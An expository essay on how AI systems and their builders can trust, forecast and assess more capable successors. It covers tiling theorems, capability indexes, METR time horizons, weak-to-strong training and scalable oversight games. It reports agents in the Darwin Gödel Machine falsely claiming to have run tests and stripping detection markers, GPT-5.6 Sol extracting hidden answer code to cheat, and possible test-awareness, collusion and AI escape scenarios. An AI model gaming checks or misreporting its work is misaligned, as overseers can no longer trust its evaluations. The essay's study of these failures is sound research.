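The follow-up also needs either a further condition on how the agent's choices are related or a requirement that it explore, which means sometimes taking actions it doesn't expect to be best, to find out what happens. Exploring is a poor way to learn about successors, though it is reasonable when the choices involve only buttons and small sums of money.

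Even a perfect tiling theorem would not show that the agent's goal is good, because an agent with a terrible goal could satisfy the same assumptions and preserve its goal just as reliably. Demski suspects that researchers could solve the problem of AI systems trusting each other without learning much about when humans should trust them. *Abram Demski*, a description of his work by the research training programme MATS, represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another. The human version of the question is when the first should trust the second.

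### Alexander's argument that a trusted successor must be less intelligent

The mathematician Samuel Alexander drew a more discouraging conclusion from similar ideas. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he argued that, by a particular measure of intelligence, a machine that knows enough about its successor must be more intelligent than the successor.

The measure uses ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on). It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω and much larger ordinals. Each ordinal corresponds to an ordered list. The list for ω + 1 contains all the natural numbers in their usual order, followed by one extra item. An ordinal is computable if a program can work out the order of the items in its list. Alexander's measure of an agent's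 intelligence is, roughly, how large a computable ordinal the agent can describe with a program while knowing that the program describes a genuine ordinal.

Suppose that A knows the code of B, and also knows that B is truthful, so that everything B knows is true.

1. A can use B's code to list all the programs that B knows to describe ordinals.
2. Because B is truthful, A knows that all of these programs really do describe ordinals.
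3. A can write one program that joins all their lists end to end and adds one more item.
4. A knows that this new program describes an ordinal, and the ordinal is larger than any that B knows.

A is therefore more intelligent than B on this measure if A designed B alone and knows both B's code and its truthfulness. A series of machines built this way can't continue forever, because any series of ordinals in which each is smaller than the last must end. The descending series of formal systems ends for the same reason. Alexander presented his results as evidence against an intelligence explosion, and in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) he concluded that an idealised machine cannot create a more intelligent one without outside help.

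The argument is valid, but the second step requires A to *know* that B is truthful. A builder who is 99 per cent sure can't use that step to establish anything for certain. A machine can easily create a more intelligent successor if it doesn't insist on knowing that the successor is truthful. The warehouse robot that uses T₀ could write a program that reasons in T₁, since the extra axioms are simple to state. The old robot can't prove that the new one is truthful, but by Alexander's own argument the new one would be more intelligent, because it knows the old robot's code and takes the old robot's proofs to be correct.

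Alexander's assumptions also leave out most of what people want from a better machine. His agents have unlimited time, so a machine that thinks a million times faster doesn't score higher. Skill at chess doesn't count either, unless it comes with knowledge of larger ordinals. And the measure treats an agent as a closed system, while a real successor could run experiments and learn things that weren't in its builder's code.

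Alexander's result therefore doesn't refute Good's argument, which never required the builder to certify the better machine. The result is more useful as a warning about certification, because it shows that, on his measure, a builder can't know for certain both the code and the truthfulness of a successor more intelligent than itself.

### Gödel machines, with and without proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published *Gödel Machines*, a design for a program that requires a proof before each change to itself. One part of the program works on whatever task its owner has set, and the other searches for proofs about the program itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe the program's hardware, its code, what is known about its environment and the quantity it should maximise.

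The machine can rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that doing so now will yield more reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Schmidhuber argued that every change is the best available choice, given the axioms, because the proof already covers the possibility of finding something better by waiting.

As Schmidhuber acknowledged, Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit the design because some useful changes cannot be proved useful. The Löbian obstacle adds a difficulty when the new code will act on proofs that the old code has not seen. The old code can then approve the new code only if it can prove the benefit without assuming that all proofs in its system are correct. Such a proof may well be possible for a particular change, such as a faster way to sort a list, but it is harder for a general handover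 to a more capable prover.

Proving that a change will help is also hopelessly difficult for most large programs. Jenny Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) and used test scores instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read, edit and run code. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

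1. It selects an agent from the archive, usually favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The selected agent examines records of its failures and changes its own software.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems.
4. If the new agent still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Keeping weaker agents lets the system return to an idea that helps only after several more changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose between them. Versions of the system that couldn't keep an archive, or couldn't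 improve the agent that makes the changes, did worse.

The gains are large, although picking the best of many agents by test score tends to exaggerate the winner's ability a little. The language model also stayed the same throughout, so the successors were better at using it, which is a smaller step than building a more capable model.

The experiment also showed what can go wrong when a high score replaces a proof. Some agents claimed to have run tests on their code when they had not. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this and wrote a check that looked for special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, and the false claims continued. The researchers noticed because they could read the changes, but they would have approved the agent if they had relied on the score alone.

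A test score also measures only the agent that took the test. Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. An agent that solves many problems may make bad changes to itself, while a weaker one may produce better descendants. They therefore judged an agent partly by its descendants' scores, which helped them choose which agents to develop further, but only after they had built and tested some of those descendants.

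## AI models since 2023: how well the next generation was forecast and measured

Researchers also try to forecast how capable large AI models will be before anyone builds them. Companies have released enough of these models since 2023 that some of the forecasts can now be compared with the actual models.

These forecasts test only part of a predecessor's ability to predict its successor. Each model helps to build the next one, but people still direct the work. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found that its AI agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, on METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The forecasters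 also still do some things better than the models, whereas none of Deep Blue's designers could match it at chess. Most of the forecasts are of scores, which is like forecasting that Deep Blue will win without having to know its moves.

### A steady index

Epoch AI, a non-profit organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one number. A single benchmark can't compare models released years apart, because old models fail almost every problem on a hard one and new models solve almost every problem on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and chooses the values that best fit all the results. Roughly,

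expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is larger for benchmarks on which scores rise more steeply. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Epoch fixed the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

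In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Since then the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated the rate at about 15 points a year from April 2024.

Epoch's table of scores can be used to check a very simple forecast. A straight line fitted to the scores of the six record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5 reaches about 162 on 9 June 2026, ten months after GPT-5's release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5. It was the seventh model after GPT-5 to set a record, and all seven scored within 2.4 points of the line, equivalent to about two months of progress.

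The check is slightly generous because it uses scores that Epoch had calculated by September 2026, while a forecaster in August 2025 would have had older estimates. It also begins after the trend had changed. Among models without this kind of reasoning, the record rose by only 6 points a year. Extending that line to June 2026 gives about 144, which is too low by more than a year of progress at the new rate.

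Forecasters may also notice such a change late. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted results that had been left out. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. It came out about a year and a half after the first of those models.

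If a model sets a new record on 3 December 2026, Epoch currently expects it to score about 168.8, with a 90 per cent chance of a score between 165.2 and 175.0. That range is wide, covering about eight months of progress. Epoch assumes that the trend will continue, so another break in the trend like the one in 2024 could put the score outside the range.

### Tests that models outgrow

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much more suddenly than the index. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch maintains. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent about fourteen months later. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the original set had 50 problems and Astra attempted a corrected set of 43. Correcting faulty problems can raise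 a score without any change in the model.

Even so, a jump of this size doesn't require a sudden jump in general ability. Suppose a benchmark's difficulty is 7.4 points above the best model's capability, and a in Epoch's formula is 0.4. If the best model's capability then rises steadily by 14 points a year, the scores are:

| Months later | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 8 | 68% |
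| 12 | 93% |
| 14 | 97% |

So a forecaster who knows the rate of general progress also needs to know how hard the benchmark is. If the difficulty in this example were 7 points higher, models would reach every score six months later, and the expected score after eight months would be 12 per cent instead of 68 per cent.

Experts have made large errors in forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked about AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a score of 14 per cent, and the actual score was 33 per cent. The Institute took recent benchmark results as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

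One question is weak evidence about forecasters in general, and a median doesn't show how uncertain each expert was. Measuring the error in percentage points can also make a forecast look worse than it was. If scores on this benchmark rise as steeply as in the example, they go from 14 to 33 per cent in less than three months, so the experts may have been nearly right about the speed of progress and slightly wrong about the date.

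A benchmark stops being useful for forecasting once models solve nearly all of it. Stanford HAI (2026), a Stanford University institute that publishes an annual survey of AI, observes that models now reach that point within months on tests that were meant to stay hard for years. In the example, models 14 and 30 points better than the one that scored 97 per cent would both score over 99.9 per cent. Researchers then have to write harder problems, and they need people or machines that can still check whether an answer is correct.

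High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. In a trial listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch gave six models tasks from its own daily work in November 2026. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its index. A forecaster could therefore predict the next index score correctly but misjudge whether the model could replace an employee.

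### How long a task a model can complete

METR uses a measure that is easier to relate to ordinary work. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Measuring it takes four steps:

1. METR estimates how long each task takes people, partly by paying programmers to do some of them. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which took people about eight hours.
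2. The model attempts the tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

If h is the time horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where a larger b means that success falls off more quickly. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the time horizon is not how long the model runs. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish such a task in ten minutes.

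At least one forecast based on this measure seems to have held. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that slightly improved versions were unlikely to be dangerous. It later tested one of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. But the uncertainty ranged from 75 to 350 minutes, so only a very large departure from the trend would have been obvious.

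METR's measure is weakest for the most capable models because testing them requires the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Anthropic cites METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, as "at least" 16 hours.

### One model with three time horizons

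In June 2026 the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

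| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

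None of the three rules is clearly right, because an attempt to cheat doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Suppose it cheats on ten long tasks and could have solved four of them without cheating. Counting all ten as failures understates its ability, and counting them as successes overstates it. Leaving them out discards most of the information about long horizons, which is why the middle interval extends beyond five years of full-time work.

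A time horizon measures a model's ability only if the model is trying to do the task as the testers intended. Similarly, a chess program's results are a poor measure of its strength if someone may have set it to lose. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently aiming for a high score, which it could get on some tasks without doing the work, so METR needed to know what the model was trying to do before it could measure its ability.

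METR still had to decide how dangerous the model was. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. Epoch's index later supported this, with a score of 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol against the record of 162.5. Using the trend was reasonable when the direct measurement had failed, but evaluators can't then use the resulting estimate as evidence that the trend has continued.

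METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. But METR said it might worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently in tests than elsewhere, so a clean record would not show whether a successor had fewer faults or was better at hiding them.

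### Claude rates work on the next Claude

Anthropic measures its models' part in building their successors as well as their abilities. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August. The figure uses a scale that Epoch developed and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3 AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it leads, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

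In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Claude had led less than 1 per cent of the work in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives 1 per cent in March, but the rise is about the same size with either figure.

Anthropic built the index from internal records, such as messages between staff, and used its own models to rate them. The models might give Claude too much credit. In February they rated less than 1 per cent of the work as led by Claude, so they can have wrongly given Claude the lead in no more than that share. If Anthropic rated similar records in the same way in August, such mistakes can explain little of the 26 per cent. But they probably become more common as more work falls near the boundary between collaborating and leading. Researchers could check this by rating a random sample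 of the records themselves, without seeing the models' ratings.

AI also does most of the checking of Claude's work. Mint reports that one monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The company's staff therefore depend on AI both to build the next model and to choose which parts of that work to look at.

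### An outside estimate of the speed-up

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's progress from August to October 2026. The Indian Express reported that the Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The models' own progress sped up by much less. METR estimated that their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

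The employees may have overestimated their productivity, but both figures could also be accurate. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, and may spend the extra time on less important projects. Self-reported productivity is therefore a poor way to forecast how much better the next model will be.

The estimate of 1.9 also depends on METR's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

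Epoch's public scores suggest that Anthropic was also catching up. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and then by about 22 points a year until June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But its best model in September 2025 was 3 points behind the record, and Claude Fable 5 set a new record that June. About a fifth of the 15.6 points Anthropic gained between those two models just closed the gap. The comparison uses only three models, so the exact ratio means little.

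Few people had forecast a speed-up of this size. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. These forecasts may be less wrong than they look, since METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3. Thezvi also points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, but outside forecasters had only the public models to work from.

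Outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said details of what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

Access to private data also left some questions open for METR and Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of automated research.

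## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger models

METR could recognise GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating because its staff knew what an honest solution to each task would look like. People who assess a later model may have to judge work they could not have done themselves. Researchers have studied this problem by having weaker AI models judge or train stronger ones, and in 2026 mathematicians began to face it in practice.

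### When checking is easier than finding

Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes longer, because someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to get to 83. If the two primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still check the answer instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find it in a practical amount of time.

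A complete mathematical proof is similar. Each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a reader can check the lines one at a time without knowing how anybody thought of them. A patient reader, or a fairly simple program, could in principle check a proof written by a far more capable mind.

Checking can be hard even when the rules are exact. To confirm that a chess move is the best one, a judge has to rule out all the others, which is about as hard as finding the best move.

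A long research plan is even harder to judge. Suppose a successor proposes a ten-year programme to cure a disease. The steps don't follow from one another by fixed rules, and the plan's quality depends on experiments nobody has run and alternatives nobody has written down. The judge must also consider what the plan leaves out. A missing step in a proof leaves a line that doesn't follow, but a plan can omit a serious side effect even when every sentence in it is true.

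### 722 manuscripts and a proof checker

In October 2026 OpenAI released many new mathematical results that should have been easy to check. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says they came from an unreleased model, which used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counts 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems.

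Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. Someone who trusts Lean can accept such a proof without following the argument. They also avoid the Löbian obstacle, because they check each proof as it arrives and don't have to establish that everything the model proves is true.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results in the 700 works had a Lean version. Readers needed expertise to judge the rest. OpenAI had described a similar need in February, when it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

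Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of the withdrawn papers and affected two related ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 others. These 17 papers are 2.4 per cent of the release, but the share with faults may be higher, because readers find errors only in the papers they study. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

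Some experts couldn't judge the manuscripts at all. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of their favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. A proof is easy to check only if it is written in a form the judge can follow.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this could write a statement that looks like a famous problem but is much easier to prove. The person or system that translates a problem into Lean therefore matters a great deal. For a smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's staff helped formalise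 the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

OpenAI's best-known result is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen believes that the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If they did, mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the result is true are studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

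In late October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists tried to verify it. At five pages a day, one reader would need about 230 days to get through it.

Even with these problems, formal proof is the most favourable case for a weak judge. The judge has to understand the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

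### Training a stronger model on a weaker model's answers

AI companies often train a model by having people rate its answers, so a model trained on questions that its raters can't judge may learn their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built a small version of this situation at OpenAI, in which a weak model took the place of the people:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and measured its score.
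2. The small model answered new questions, and they trained a large model on those answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best score it could reach.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the best score the large model had recovered:

performance gap recovered = (large model's score − small model's score) / (best score − small model's score).

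Suppose the small model scores 60 per cent, the best score is 90 per cent, and the large model scores 75 per cent after learning from the small one. The large model has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or half of the gap. If it had copied all of the small model's mistakes, it would have scored 60 per cent and recovered none of the gap.

Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 trained GPT-4. Rewarding the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with its teacher, raised this to nearly 80 per cent, which would be a score of 84 per cent in the example. The method worked much less well at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. This was discouraging, because companies use such predictions to train models to behave well.

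A student can outperform its teacher here because it already knows most of what it needs. A professional translator reading a beginner's faulty exercises would see that the task was to translate from French, and could then do it better than the beginner. This works best when the beginner's mistakes follow no pattern. If the beginner always mistranslates a certain word the same way, the translator might conclude that the exercise requires that translation.

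Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiment may have been too easy. A superhuman model will probably know human habits well, so it could learn to imitate its human teachers' errors more readily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 had also read a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers for a superhuman model to read. Researchers can calculate the recovered gap only for questions that people can answer or check, because the third step needs correct answers.

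### Later results on weak teachers

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical upper and lower limits on the student's errors, and finds that they depend mainly on the teacher and on what the training rewards. The teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Too much training on the teacher's answers makes the student worse, because it starts to learn the teacher's mistakes.

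The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as they disagree. This would be very useful if the assumptions held, because a teacher can measure disagreement without an answer key. But a student that had learned something false would also disagree with its teacher, and the teacher may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 shared their findings with one another and recovered 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about 18,000 dollars.

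The teacher in this experiment had about half a billion parameters and the student about four billion, both tiny by current standards. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tests, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, but the 97 per cent result has so far been shown only for small models.

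The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics test, one agent found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so it could score highly without learning anything from the weak teacher. The researchers had taken care to remove such patterns from their tests. They recognised this one as a shortcut because they understood the method.

### Separate ratings for judges and for the judged

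A weaker model can assess what a stronger one does instead of training it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how this gets harder as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or correctly judge the other, the Houdini. They used the results of all the pairings to give each model two Elo ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini, with the formula used in chess.

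They compared these ratings with a measure of general ability taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise with general ability, then level off. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so more general ability doesn't help a model that has found this rule.

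One of the games was debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks a side. The hope is that a judge who would never have found a flaw in an argument can recognise it once the other debater points it out. In Engels and colleagues' version, the debaters argued for three rounds before the judge read the transcript.

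One encouraging result was that more capable models were better judges, while in the main test more capable debaters were no better at fooling the judge. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' result, because each debater's skill works against the other's. On one of the four sets of questions, however, more capable judges were hardly better.

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the judged system scored 400 points higher than the judge on general ability. At that gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

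| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly a killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7 per cent, but a judge who guessed at random would be right in half of all debates. Guessing almost never succeeds in the other games, so the debate result is much weaker than it looks beside the others. The estimates also come from lines fitted to a limited set of models in simplified games. Engels and colleagues assume that both debaters argue sincerely, and warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to mislead the judge.

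### Splitting a large gap into steps

Engels and colleagues use the term "nested scalable oversight" for a chain of assessments in which each system judges a slightly stronger one. Their estimates for the four games are already based on the best number of steps.

Suppose the system at the top is D points above the first judge in general ability, and n equal steps lead up to it. Let A be the judge's advantage in the game, in rating points, when it assesses a system exactly as capable as itself. If a point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, their model gives

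chance that every step succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))ⁿ.

With D = 1,000 and A = 600, the results are:

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |

Dividing the gap into steps helps a lot at first, because each judge faces an easier opponent. But a judge with this advantage still fails about 3 per cent of the time against a system no more capable than itself, so every extra step adds some risk. In this example, five or six steps are best.

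Splitting one step into several smaller ones lowers the chance of success if the judged system has the advantage at equal ability. With A = −200 and D = 200, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 2 per cent. Engels and colleagues also found that one step appeared best whenever the game favoured the Houdini. A developer therefore needs to know which side the task favours before relying on a series of small steps, and for most real tasks nobody has measured this.

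### Ten assessments in a row

Ten independent assessments, each 95 per cent reliable, have about a 60 per cent chance of all being right, which is close to the table's figure for ten steps. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, each assessment would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

The errors may not be independent, because the stages may share training data, tests and methods. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 5 per cent chance that every stage has the same blind spot and misjudges its successor, and that otherwise they all judge correctly. The chance that all ten are right is then 95 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent if their errors were independent. But a second opinion becomes useless. If two assessors each miss a flaw 5 per cent of the time, both will miss it only 0.25 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 5 per cent of the time when they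 have the same blind spot, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

Reliability could also fall as the work gets harder to assess. If it starts at 95 per cent and drops by one percentage point at each stage, to 86 per cent at the tenth, the chance that all ten assessments are right is about 37 per cent.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes how such errors could affect a plan in which each AI agent helps people align the next, which means giving it the goals its developers intend. The plan could go wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it, because some of the research tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so people and agents could both overlook the same systematic errors. The developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next agent when they had not, whereas developers who found no way to align it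 would know that they had failed.

### Research that no program can grade

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on vague tasks of this sort. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credit to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results in the role of conference reviewers.

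They rejected both papers, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had completed all the engineering, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests and drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the two questions, showed nearly all the same faults.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They were well qualified, though, because unlike someone checking a multiplication, they had already spent months working on the same questions. A predecessor can't prepare that way to judge a successor whose work is beyond it.

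Reviewers without such preparation are less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a second run of the review would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. These experts were judging work by their peers, so no gap in ability made the task harder.

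The agents could also get reviews from AI. One reviewer, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It noticed many of the faults that the human authors later criticised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

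Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems can judge research better than they can do it. As they acknowledge, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. A proper test would need to include some good papers to see whether the AI reviewer accepts them.

### A model that trains a slightly stronger one

AI agents did much better on research problems that a program could score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a training method, tested it on a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

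Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

One part of the study resembles a predecessor training its successor. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's index, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

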